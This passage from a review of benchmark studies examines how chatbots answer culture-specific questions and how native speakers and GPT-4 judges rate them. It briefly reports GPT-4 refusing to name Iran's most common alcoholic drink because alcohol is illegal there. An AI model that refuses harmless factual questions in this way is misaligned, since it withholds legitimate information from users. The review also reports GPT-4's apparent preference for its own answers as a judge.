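With one annotator per language, the missing references are only one possible explanation for the Fijian result. Another is the quality of GPT-4 Turbo's Fijian. Annotators noted nine spelling or grammar mistakes by the model, eight of them in Fijian, and the Fijian annotator recorded some badly worded sentences as factual problems.

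The agnostic questions were also probably easier for reasons unrelated to culture. They were short, free of jargon, and taken from a forum for simple explanations. Many more websites explain why smoking harms the heart than discuss the funerals of Burundian kings. Lack of information about Burundi is part of what the comparison should detect, but a chatbot might do just as badly on an obscure question about chemistry, and the study has no obscure agnostic questions to test that. Chatbots also had more dates and names to get wrong in the specific questions. All of these differences would widen the gap, and I expect them to matter more than anything else in the design.

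GPT-4 Turbo both translated the agnostic questions into German and Hindi and answered them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that its translations may be worse than a person's. Clumsy translations would worsen the agnostic answers of all three chatbots and so narrow the gap. GPT-4 Turbo might also answer questions better when they are in its own phrasing, which would widen the gap for that chatbot alone. There is little sign of this, since its estimated gap was about half that of Claude 3 Opus.

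Finally, one of the researchers rated the English answers. Someone who expects chatbots to struggle with cultural questions may look harder for faults in the answers to them, and annotators can't be blinded to which questions are cultural. This bias would widen the gap, but English accounts for only a fifth of the ratings, and the English differences in the table are modest. Repeating the regression without English would be a simple check.

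Some of the annotators' comments do point to a lack of cultural knowledge. They recorded 11 cases in which an answer referred to the wrong culture, all on culturally specific questions. The Kirundi annotator rejected an answer by Claude 3 Opus because it was about Rwanda and was written in Kinyarwanda, the closely related language spoken there. The absence of such cases among agnostic answers means little, because an answer to a question that isn't about a particular culture could hardly make this error. But easier agnostic questions can't explain why a chatbot asked about Burundi describes Rwanda.

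### Adding human-written answers

Native speakers could also rate answers written by people, mixed in with the chatbots' answers and unlabeled. If the human answers also got lower ratings on culturally specific questions, the gap they shared with the chatbots' answers would come from the questions or the rating method. For example, if the gap for human answers were 0.5 in log-odds, only about 0.23 of the 0.73 that Arora and colleagues found for chatbots would be a weakness particular to chatbots.

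CaLMQA includes human answers to 976 culturally specific questions, but the annotators saw some of these answers when they were given as references, so a fair test would need new answers or new annotators. The writers should also be free to look things up, because a Burundian who knows the story of Ntare may not know how scientists estimate the temperature of the Earth's core.

CARE is closer to such a test in scale. Guo and colleagues collected 3,490 questions, some about foreign cultures, and about 31,700 answers with native speakers' judgements, mainly to train chatbots. Nine native speakers ranked nine language models' answers to each question and rated them from 1 to 10 on how well they fitted local expectations. As a check, nine more people each rated answers to 75 questions.

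In CARE, Krippendorff's alpha between the first and second sets of ratings was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. CaLMQA has no comparable figure because no second person rated the same answers. The high agreement in CARE shows that native speakers can judge cultural answers consistently. Agreement was easier, though, because the models ranged from small ones to GPT-4o, which made many differences in quality obvious, and because Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial subjects.

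However, CARE can't show whether chatbots do worse on specific questions than on agnostic ones. One of its main sources was Aya, a collection of questions and answers written by native speakers. The researchers removed Aya's generic questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has, and kept 1,324 of 4,909 questions in Chinese, 600 of 3,264 in Japanese and 457 of 14,210 in Arabic. The discarded questions would be a good source of agnostic questions for a future study, since native speakers wrote them and they wouldn't need translation.

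CARE also includes human-written answers, but in its main results an automated judge scored each chatbot's answer by how well it matched the human one. The human answers therefore can't serve as a control in those results.

The scores do show that the size of the gap can depend heavily on which culturally specific questions a study includes. Google's Gemma2-27B, a 2024 model, averaged 7.76 out of 10 on Arabic questions about social norms but 3.50 on those about language, proverbs and slang. A study could find no gap if it sampled mostly questions about social norms, or a very large one if it sampled mostly questions about language.

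### A design that would isolate the effect

A better study would start with pairs of questions that differ in little except their cultural content. For example, researchers could pair a question about the rules of Teen Patti with one about the rules of chess, because good answers to both have a similar structure. Chess is much better documented, though, so the researchers should also match the two questions in each pair by how much has been written about their subjects. Native speakers would write both questions in their own language, and people not rating the answers would choose which pairs to use.

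With 50 pairs per language, and different agnostic questions in each, a few easy questions could no longer affect every language at once. At least three annotators would rate each answer, without knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. They would have the same kind of reference for both questions in a pair. The analysis would then use this model:

hidden score = question type + author (person or chatbot) + extra effect of type for chatbots + annotator + question + random variation

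The third term matters most here because it measures how much more ratings drop on culturally specific questions for chatbot answers than for people's answers. It would still combine missing cultural knowledge with any difficulty expressing that knowledge in the language. Separating the two requires asking about the same culture in more than one language.

CaLMQA's annotators earned $7.50 for each question with three answers, or $2.50 per answer. At that rate, having three people rate four answers to each of 100 questions would cost $3,000 per language, before fees and the cost of writing the human answers. For languages like Kirundi, finding annotators may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Arora and colleagues used only one annotator per language, partly because they struggled to find more qualified people for low-resource languages.

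## Ninety thousand judgements in ten Indian languages: the PARIKSHA study

CaLMQA's ratings came from one annotator per language. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three native speakers judge every item in ten Indian languages and collected about 90,000 judgements. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the same items. GPT-4 agreed with the native speakers less on culturally specific questions than on questions about health and finance. The paper does not report whether the chatbots' answers to the culturally specific questions were worse.

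### Twenty questions per language

The languages are Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Gujarati, Kannada, Odia, Malayalam and Punjabi. For each one, native speakers wrote five questions on health, five on finance and ten on its speakers' culture. One Kannada question is why film actors become prominent in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. A finance question is how a debit card differs from a credit card, and a health question is how to improve one's posture. Most of the health and finance questions are probably culturally agnostic, although the researchers call them only "non-cultural".

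People wrote both kinds of question directly in each language, so poor translation can't explain a difference between the two groups, whereas it might in CaLMQA. In an earlier pilot, which Watts and colleagues finished in March 2024, native speakers supplied cultural questions in English, a translation program put them into five Indian languages, and native speakers checked the results. The main study's health and finance questions were similar across the ten languages, so that group covers far fewer subjects than its 100 questions suggest.

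The study tested 30 models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Twenty were tuned for Indian languages, mostly built on small open-weight models. The other ten were multilingual and included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3 70B. Of the 30 models, 20 answered in Hindi and 12 to 15 answered in each of the other languages.

### The annotators

Watts and colleagues recruited the annotators through Karya, an Indian data company that employs people in every state and focuses on rural and marginalised communities. They believe theirs was the first evaluation of language models to include these communities. But they recorded nothing about the annotators except that they were native speakers, so readers cannot tell how many lived in villages or whether villagers judged differently from people in cities.

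Most of the annotators had never worked with a chatbot's answers. They did the tasks on smartphones, so the researchers kept the reading manageable by telling the models to write no more than 300 words and truncating longer answers. Annotators spent about five minutes on each item and earned ten rupees for it. If that rate applied to every judgement, they earned about 900,000 rupees, or roughly $11,000 at the time.

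### Pairwise comparisons and Elo ratings

In the pairwise task, an annotator read a question and two unlabelled answers, chose the better one or called a tie, and then recorded a 20- to 35-second spoken explanation. The guidelines discouraged ties unless both answers were worthless or impossible to assess. The majority verdict became the final result, and if all three verdicts differed, the result was a tie.

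PARIKSHA compared every pair of models on every question. In Hindi, 20 models form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, which makes 3,800 comparisons over 20 questions. The researchers repeated 10% of these with the answers in the opposite order, bringing the total to 4,180. The annotators and GPT-4 each gave the same verdict as before on more than 90% of the repeats, so the order of the answers had little influence.

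Elo ratings, best known from chess, turn such results into one number per model. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the probability that A wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. (Watts and colleagues print the two ratings in reverse order, which would make the stronger model the likely loser.) After each game, a chess player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual result, E is the expected result and K sets the size of the adjustment. Recent games therefore count for more than old ones. This suits people, whose ability changes over time, but a model's ability stays the same throughout its comparisons.

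For their main rankings, the researchers therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the comparisons at once and ignores their order. Each model i has a strength p_i, and:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Setting p_i equal to 10^(R_i/400) turns this into the Elo formula. In Hindi, the annotators' verdicts gave GPT-4o a rating of 1607 and Llama-3 70B a rating of 1457. With this 150-point lead, GPT-4o has an expected score of about 70% against Llama-3 70B.

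Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so one model needs a fixed value. The published tables set Meta's Llama-2 7B, one of the weakest models, at 800 in every language. A model rated 1400 in Hindi and Marathi is equally far ahead of Llama-2 7B in both languages, but its answers may be much better in one than in the other.

### Direct ratings

In the second task, annotators judged one answer at a time. If they ticked a box marked "gibberish", the answer received the lowest score on everything. Otherwise, they scored it out of two for language and out of two for task quality (how well it did what the question asked), and added one point if it contained no hallucinations (false statements), for a maximum of 5.

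Each of the 2,880 answers received three scores from each of three annotators, which makes 25,920 judgements. The 21,690 comparisons, with three verdicts each, added 65,070. The total is 90,990, but all the judgements concern the same 200 questions, an average of about 455 per question.

As with CaLMQA's ten agnostic questions, collecting many judgements per question does little to show how the models would do on other questions. In the Elo tables, GPT-4o's Hindi rating has a margin of only 16 points either way. Watts and colleagues describe resampling the data to obtain such margins but do not mention resampling whole questions, so the margins probably leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. They acknowledge that they had few questions, and point out that comparing every pair of models on hundreds of questions would produce too many comparisons for people to judge.

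### Agreement on cultural questions

The table gives Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the languages, with percentage agreement in brackets. The last column compares GPT-4 with the combined verdict of the three annotators.

| Task | Questions | Among annotators | Annotators and GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise | Cultural | 0.50 (67%) | 0.44 (65%) |
| Pairwise | Health and finance | 0.57 (73%) | 0.55 (73%) |
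| Pairwise | All | 0.54 (70%) | 0.49 (69%) |
| Direct | Cultural | 0.47 (71%) | 0.24 (57%) |
| Direct | Health and finance | 0.49 (70%) | 0.37 (65%) |
| Direct | All | 0.49 (70%) | 0.31 (61%) |

GPT-4 agreed least with the annotators when it directly rated answers to cultural questions. Watts and colleagues conclude that it lacked the cultural context to judge such answers well.

The pairwise results support this conclusion only modestly. GPT-4's kappa was 0.11 lower on cultural questions than on the others, but the annotators' agreement with one another also fell, by 0.07. Much of the drop may therefore have occurred because the answers to cultural questions were harder to compare, or because judging them depended more on taste.

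In direct rating, by contrast, the annotators agreed about equally well on both kinds of question, while GPT-4's kappa fell by 0.13. GPT-4 and the annotators had different instructions, however, which weakens what would otherwise be much better evidence that GPT-4 was missing something. Annotators had to check an answer's facts, often by searching online, and could give full marks for task quality only if they found no hallucinations. GPT-4's instructions for task quality concerned only how well the answer followed the question. Its instructions for hallucinations mainly asked whether the answer was consistent with "the input content provided", a test better suited to summaries of a document than to this study, where the input was just a question.

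If a chatbot invents a plausible reason for the Telugu custom of a woman's parents paying for the birth of her first child, an annotator who spots the invention should take marks off under both headings, but GPT-4 could follow its instructions and take off none. If the chatbots invented more in their answers to cultural questions, GPT-4 would therefore agree less with the annotators on those questions even if it knew the customs. Giving GPT-4 the annotators' guidelines would show how much of the drop in agreement remains.

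The pairwise figures for all questions also make GPT-4 look slightly more like a human annotator than it was. A combined verdict is more reliable than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. As a rough illustration, suppose there are only two possible verdicts and annotators make independent mistakes. If two annotators agree 70% of the time, a fourth annotator would agree with the majority of three about 76% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4.

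### The weakest languages

GPT-4 agreed least with the annotators in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi in pairwise comparison, and in Bengali and Odia in direct rating. In Odia, annotators gave the 20 answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, an average of 0 out of 5, while GPT-4 gave the same answers an average of 4.60. Watts and colleagues looked at some examples and found that GPT-4 was worse than the annotators at detecting grammatical mistakes in Indian languages.

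The annotators and GPT-4 agreed more on how models ranked than on single items. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. For the Elo rankings, tau averaged 0.76, so the annotators and GPT-4 ordered about 88% of the pairs the same way. Tau was 0.82 even in Marathi, where they often disagreed about individual comparisons, because many of these disagreements cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. For direct rating, tau averaged 0.65. Bengali was lowest in both tasks, at 0.66 for pairwise comparison and 0.43 for direct rating.

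### Few ties, and higher ranks for GPT-4

GPT-4 called fewer ties than the annotators, even though the annotators' guidelines discouraged ties. When the annotators found hallucinations in both answers, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the annotators. Picking a winner is not always a mistake, since a single false statement counted as a hallucination and one answer might have contained many more. But when Watts and colleagues read a sample of the ties, they found that GPT-4 sometimes chose between two answers that were both gibberish, and that confidently stated falsehoods misled it more easily.

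Ties also pull the Elo ratings closer together. Because Llama-2 7B stays at 800, the other models' ratings move down towards it. In Punjabi, Llama-3 70B had a rating of 1308 from the annotators and 1736 from GPT-4. It was second in both rankings, so the higher rating doesn't mean that GPT-4 placed it higher relative to the other models.

To look for self-preference, the researchers compared the average ranks that GPT-4 and the annotators gave the 11 models that had answered in most of the languages. GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher than the annotators did, the largest increase for any model. Watts and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 favours its own answers. It also ranked GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo higher, by 0.6 and 0.4 places. But it ranked Google's Gemma 7B, which has no connection with OpenAI, 1.3 places higher, so a model could gain nearly as much for some other reason.

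In the direct ratings, GPT-4 seems to have been generous to almost every model. Averaged over the ten languages, it gave its own answers 4.96 out of 5, while the annotators gave them 2.87. The gap was almost as large for Meta's Llama-3 8B, which GPT-4 gave 4.53 and the annotators gave 2.61. These averages could hide some self-preference, because GPT-4's score for its own answers had almost no room to rise.

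### The task changes the ranking

The choice of task also changed the annotators' own rankings. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o came first in seven languages and Llama-3 70B in three. In direct rating, Llama-3 70B came first in six languages and GPT-4o in four.

The winner changed between direct rating and pairwise comparison in Gujarati, Malayalam and Odia. In all three languages, Llama-3 70B's biggest advantage in direct rating was its score for language, which always made up two of the five points. In pairwise comparison, annotators could decide for themselves how much a clumsy sentence mattered compared with a more useful explanation.

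Some of the Hindi results are harder to explain:

| Model | Elo rating | Pairwise rank | Direct score (out of 5) | Direct rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1607 | 1 | 4.95 | 1 |
| Aya-23 35B | 1549 | 2 | 4.15 | 9 |
| SamwaadLLM | 1521 | 3 | 4.15 | 8 |
| Gemma 7B | 1070 | 16 | 1.90 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1024 | 17 | 4.50 | 5 |

Annotators gave GPT-3.5-Turbo's Hindi answers nearly perfect scores when rating them one at a time, but in comparisons the model finished slightly behind Gemma 7B, whose answers had scored less than half as much. Length could be part of the reason. Both the annotators and GPT-4 slightly preferred longer answers, and a short, correct answer can get full marks by itself but look thin beside a detailed one. However, this preference seems too weak to explain Gemma 7B's lead on its own. Different people may also have done the two tasks and disagreed about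 what makes a good answer.

Odia shows the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2 7B both scored zero in direct rating, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's Elo rating of 926 gives it an expected score of 67% against Llama-2 7B. Annotators who thought both models' answers worthless still tended to prefer GPT-3.5-Turbo's. A developer choosing between the two models could use that preference, but someone deciding whether to offer either to Odia speakers would need the direct ratings.

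Most annotators found pairwise comparison easier and quicker. They found hallucinations a tricky idea, and searching for facts took time.

### No scores by type of question

Watts and colleagues report quality scores by model and by language, but they separate cultural questions from the rest only when measuring agreement. PARIKSHA therefore shows that GPT-4 and native speakers agreed less about answers to cultural questions, but it does not show whether those answers were worse.

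The direct ratings could settle this for 2024 models. Half of the 2,880 answers were to cultural questions, and annotators scored both halves on the same scale. Averaging the scores for each half separately would give a comparison like CaLMQA's, but with three annotators per answer instead of one.

### Samiksha, the successor

In 2024, the researchers planned to repeat PARIKSHA every few months with new models. Microsoft describes a later project, Samiksha, as an expansion of PARIKSHA. Microsoft and Karya run Samiksha with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public participation in AI.

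The pilot took place between June and August 2025. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) first asked five Indian health organisations what people wanted to know. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One Kannada speaker with dengue had heard that eating papaya leaves helps and asked if this was true. PARIKSHA would have classified this question as health, but a good answer depends on knowing a local remedy, so PARIKSHA's distinction between cultural and non-cultural questions was probably not very sharp.

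The researchers also had speakers adapt 260 English questions from a real health chatbot into each language, but left them out of the evaluation. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone. Others named medicines or government schemes that did not carry over well to another region.

Annotators again found comparisons quicker than direct ratings, and they struggled to judge accuracy. GPT-4o, one of two automated judges in the pilot, gave almost everything top marks, and its scores correlated with the annotators' at only about 0.13.

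The full study, *Samiksha* by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, uses 23,785 natively written questions about health, law, education and finance, more than 100 times as many as PARIKSHA. It covers 11 languages, adding Assamese and Indian English but dropping Odia, one of the languages in which GPT-4's direct ratings had differed most from the annotators'. People made about 150,000 judgements of answers from 14 models, but they did not judge every model on every question. Five models received about 4,000 direct ratings each and the others about 1,000 each.

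Bhat and colleagues also changed the direct ratings. Annotators now judged whether they would trust an answer, rather than whether it was accurate. They ticked faults, such as missing details or poor word choice, and scored how well the answer showed an understanding of their local context. Each of the four resulting scores ran from 1 to 3.

The two tasks now disagreed about OpenAI's GPT-5, which came last of the 14 models in direct rating but second in pairwise comparison, behind Google's Gemma 3 27B. Bhat and colleagues found its answers wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India. Direct rating may have exaggerated these weaknesses, because any two faults in the same category (content or language), however minor, gave an answer the lowest mark for that category. In a comparison, an annotator could overlook such faults if the answer was more informative than the other one. The direct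 scores were also close, with only 0.25 points between first and last place.

The direct scores and the comparisons also conflict on how good the answers were overall. The average direct score was 2.57 out of 3, which suggests that most answers were good. But annotators said that both answers were bad in 23.8% of comparisons, and that both were good in only 0.6%. The 0.6% is easy to understand, since people can usually find a reason to prefer one of two good answers, but the 23.8% is hard to reconcile with such high scores.

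The models differed most on local understanding, where the best scored 0.30 points higher than the worst. Some Bengali answers assumed that the user lived in Bangladesh. One model recommended Bangladeshi payment services instead of Indian ones when asked about paying an electricity bill online. This resembles the CaLMQA answer that described Rwanda to someone asking about Burundi, but it is more forgivable because most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and the researchers' instructions to the models did not mention India.

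Samiksha has no culturally agnostic questions, so it can't measure a quality gap between the two kinds either. Its organisers are instead extending the method to more places. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports a small version in Sri Lanka and interest from Brazil and Uganda.

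## Multiple choice, short answers and free text: the BLEnD and Igbo studies

CaLMQA and PARIKSHA relied on people to judge long answers. When an answer is only a few words long, a program can compare it with answers from local people, so researchers can test many more places. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this for 16 countries and regions. But local annotators who reviewed GPT-4 answers that the program had marked wrong gave them about half of the possible credit.

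### Everyday questions in 13 languages

The 16 places include regions such as West Java and Assam, and pairs of countries that share a language, such as North and South Korea. At least two native speakers from each place suggested questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. Myung and colleagues removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They inserted the name of each place and had native speakers translate the questions. Every place except the US and the UK has one set in English and one in a local language, which makes 15,000 short-answer questions in total.

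These questions are culturally specific in that their answers vary from place to place. BLEnD has no culturally agnostic questions for comparison, so it can show where a chatbot does badly but not whether culture is the reason.

Using the same templates everywhere also produces some strange questions. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, object that BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. BLEnD's annotators could mark such a question as not applicable, and its multiple-choice version leaves out any question marked this way in at least one country.

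### How local answers become the scoring key

Five people from each place answered every question, giving up to three short answers each. They were native speakers who had lived there for more than half their lives, a condition the researchers could not fully meet for North Korea. One or two local reviewers then removed answers based on a misunderstanding of the question and merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep".

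The key lists each remaining answer with its number of votes. Four people named kimchi as common school cafeteria food in South Korea, and three named rice. All five Azerbaijanis named döner as a popular street food, whereas in the UK kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips each got two votes. The most popular answer to a question averaged 3.16 votes out of five.

Short-answer scoring ignores the votes:

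score = 100 × (questions where the response contains any answer in the key) / (questions asked)

The program first strips word endings or reduces words to their basic forms, so that small grammatical differences matter less. A model gets full credit for matching an answer that only one person gave, or for listing several foods if one of them is in the key. But it gets no credit for a good answer that none of the five people mentioned.

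GPT-4, the best of the models tested, scored 83.2% on questions about the US and 25.9% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

### The effect of showing the options

The multiple-choice questions are in English only. The correct option is the local answer with the most votes, and the wrong options are mostly popular answers from other countries. The researchers used GPT-4 to exclude wrong options that meant the same as a local answer, and to invent options when there were too few.

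With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. The last column of the table corrects for this by subtracting 25 from the score and dividing the result by 0.75. All scores are for GPT-4 answering questions in English.

| Place | Short answer | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 82.8% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| West Java | 55.7% | 87.9% | 83.9% |
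| Ethiopia | 46.0% | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Northern Nigeria | 37.7% | 76.4% | 68.5% |

Guessing accounts for only part of the increase. The multiple-choice version also leaves out questions for which no answer got more than one vote, and those are presumably among the hardest to match. Because the wrong options come from other countries, a model can often choose correctly by matching dishes to countries, perhaps without using any information about when people eat them.

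The multiple-choice and short-answer versions also cover topics in different proportions. Myung and colleagues often combined one question with several sets of wrong options, so some topics have far more multiple-choice items than others. Holidays and leisure make up 58% of the multiple-choice items about Iran but only 18% of the short-answer questions.

Despite these differences, the models' average scores for each place correlated at 0.98 between the two English formats. Either format can therefore identify the places where models are weakest, but its scores don't reliably measure how much a model knows about everyday life there.

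### Answers that the program marked wrong

To find out what string matching had missed, Myung and colleagues had annotators review 120 of GPT-4's rejected answers for each place, in the local language. An answer earned one point if it applied to the general population, half a point if it made sense only in some contexts, and nothing if any part of it was completely inapplicable.

The annotators gave the answers an average of 52% of the available points. If the 120 answers were typical of all those marked wrong, a corrected score is:

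corrected score = original score + (100 − original score) × share of points awarded

| Place | Original score | Points awarded to rejected answers | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 82.8% | 82.5% | 97.0% |
| US | 83.2% | 66.7% | 94.4% |
| South Korea | 81.0% | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Spain | 79.0% | 39.2% | 87.2% |
| West Java | 55.8% | 44.6% | 75.5% |
| Assam | 49.1% | 45.8% | 72.4% |
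| Northern Nigeria | 45.9% | 36.3% | 65.5% |
| Ethiopia | 25.9% | 27.9% | 46.6% |

The correction adds an average of about 16 points across all 16 places. It reduces the gap between the US and Ethiopia from 57 points to 48, so string matching accounts for only about 9 points of the original gap.

The corrected scores are probably a little too high, because the review covered only rejected answers. If GPT-4 listed one accepted food and three foreign ones, the program gave the answer full credit, but an annotator following the review's rules would have given it none. This may have happened often in Northern Nigeria, where 22.5% of the rejected answers were lists with at least one inapplicable item.

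A later version of BLEnD still uses string matching. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the questions to 33 language-culture pairs for a public competition. They decided against software that compares meanings, because two answers can be similar when only one is correct. For example, "croissant" is close in meaning to "cake" or "bread", but may be the wrong answer to a question about breakfast in a particular place. They also added a step in which native speakers flagged any multiple-choice question with more than one correct option.

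GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer sets, with scores ranging from 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic to 85.2% for Singapore in English. The top-ranked team did no better on average. Ousidhoum and colleagues based their main results on the new sets because developers may have trained models on the original BLEnD questions. Local people accepted many of GPT-4's rejected answers, and they might well have done the same for GPT-4.1's.

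### Stereotypes and neighbouring countries

The annotators also recorded what was wrong with each of the rejected answers. Four of their categories concern how well an answer fits the place and its language:

- **Stereotypical:** it relies on a stereotype of the place, such as naming the best-known traditional dish in reply to an unrelated question.
- **Different country's view:** it describes life somewhere else, often in a neighbouring country.
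- **Unnatural language:** a native speaker would not normally phrase it that way, or it is in another language.
- **Nonsensical:** it is invented or doesn't address the question.

The other two categories were refusals and the partly correct lists described above. An answer could fall into several categories or none, so the rows below do not add up to 100%.

| Place | Stereotypical | Different country's view | Unnatural language | Nonsensical |
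| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 0.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| Spain | 1.7% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Azerbaijan | 13.3% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| North Korea | 12.5% | 12.5% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| West Java | 21.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 38.3% |
| Ethiopia | 48.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 24.2% |

Most of the stereotypes concerned food or festivals. GPT-4 answered most questions about Ethiopian food with injera, a flatbread. It suggested *dodol garut*, a traditional local sweet, as a Valentine's Day food in West Java, although people there give chocolate as they do elsewhere. For Assam, it invented a sports tournament named after the Bihu festival.

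An answer can therefore be too local as well as too foreign. A test that rewards any mention of local customs would miss answers that are too local and might encourage them. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions have some of this weakness, because a model that always picks injera will be right whenever injera is the correct option.

The answers about North Korea often described South Korea instead. GPT-4 also used South Korean words and spellings, such as *naengmyeon* for cold noodles, which North Koreans call *raengmyon*. GPT-4 wrote that Indonesians fly a flag at half-mast outside the house when a relative dies, but they usually put up a yellow flag.

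Some refusals also showed poor cultural judgement. GPT-4 declined to name the most common alcoholic drink in Iran because alcohol is illegal there, even though the local annotators had answered the question.

### CulturalBench and questions with several right answers

BLEnD's short-answer rule requires only one correct answer. The hard version of *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter. A model judges each of a question's four options separately as true or false, and it gets the point only if all four judgements are right. Five people checked each of the benchmark's 1,696 questions, which cover 45 regions.

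People scored 92.4%, while leading models of the time scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on the hard version. GPT-4o was well ahead of the others. It beat models from DeepSeek and Mistral even on questions about China and Europe, where those companies are based.

The format lowers these scores considerably. Random guessing would earn 25% on ordinary multiple choice but only about 6% (0.5⁴) here, because all four judgements must be right. If a model's four judgements were independent and equally likely to be right, the top score of 61.5% would mean that about 89% of its individual judgements were correct, since 0.89⁴ is about 0.62.

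But the strict format also reveals mistakes that ordinary multiple choice can hide. Chiu and colleagues found that models often struggled when a question had several correct answers, such as "What utensils do the Chinese usually use?" A model that associates only chopsticks with the question could pick them from a list of four and be right. In the strict format, it must also judge spoons separately, and it loses the point if it rejects them.

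*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects to the question itself, because generic statements about what a people usually do can express stereotypes. A model could get a high score by repeating those stereotypes. Requiring the model to recognise every correct option reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the options may all be clichés.

Newer scores on CulturalBench-Hard come mainly from small open models. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Cultural Reasoning on CulturalBench-Hard (CB-H) (test)* lists 44.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in April 2026, and 47.0% for the same model with the C-Mining method.

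On *CultureForest* (2026), a separate test of reasoning about cultural norms, the larger models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored above 90% on the easy level but between 51% and 57% on the hard one. The easy-level scores alone would have suggested that these models had little room to improve.

### Choosing and explaining in the Igbo study

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. Uzor and colleagues tested models on Igbo culture with 296 questions drawn from community sources and checked by native speakers, including an Igbo linguist. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts.

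Each question has a multiple-choice version and an open version, which the model must answer in two to four sentences. Most of the wrong options reflect a particular misunderstanding, such as a Western assumption, confusion with a Yoruba or Hausa custom, or a generalisation about Africa.

The study tested eight models, most of them from 2024 or 2025:

- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash;
- OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B;
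- Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B Lite;
- AfriqueQwen 14B, an open model adapted to African languages.

One native-speaking linguist scored 1,415 open answers to 59 of the questions without knowing which model had written each answer. The linguist gave each answer 0 to 2 points on each of four criteria.

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic Fidelity | accurate and culturally specific | partly accurate or superficial | wrong, invented or blank |
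| Representational Richness | rich and nuanced | basic or vague | no meaningful cultural content |
| Linguistic Quality | fluent and grammatical | understandable despite errors | largely unintelligible or in the wrong language |
| Pragmatic Proficiency | fully suited to the context | partly suited | off-topic or unsuitable |

The study had only one annotator, a linguist, so it could not measure agreement between people. It compared the linguist's ratings with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored the other seven models. Weighted kappa was 0.83 for Linguistic Quality but only 0.11 for Epistemic Fidelity, where Gemini's scores were much higher than the linguist's.

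The multiple-choice and open-answer results are very different. On the same 59 questions, across all prompt types, GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its open answers earned full marks for Epistemic Fidelity. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model earned full marks on more than 4.5% of its open answers. Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching rather than understanding of the culture.

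The multiple-choice questions look too easy. In English, even Llama 3 8B Lite chose the correct option 96.8% of the time, and some of the wrong options are easy to rule out without knowing anything about the Igbo. For a proverb about sharing within the extended family, one wrong option is to give equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Giving the models the options without the questions would show how many they could get right from the wording of the options alone.

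However, the open scores may be too low. Uzor and colleagues used the same wording in both formats, and one of their sample questions asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death. The open version lists no criteria, so a model might give a reasonable one that differs from the one in the original options.

The linguist also seems to have marked strictly. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.062 for Epistemic Fidelity over 177 answers, or 11 points in total. Since four answers earned two points each, three must have earned one point and the other 170 none. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 46 answers with two points, two with one and 129 with none. The linguist therefore rarely gave the middle grade on the three-grade scale. Annotators were instructed to give the lower score when in doubt, which may have contributed.

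This would also help to explain why Epistemic Fidelity and Representational Richness received the same score on every answer. In effect, the total out of 8 therefore counts one judgement twice. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be culturally rich. That explains why wrong answers scored zero on both, but an accurate answer of two to four sentences could still be sparse, and the linguist never gave an accurate answer a lower score for richness.

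A second annotator might have accepted more of the answers, as local people did in BLEnD. But strict marking can't easily explain why the same linguist gave full marks to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 11 times as often as to GPT-4o mini. The two models' scores were much closer on multiple choice.

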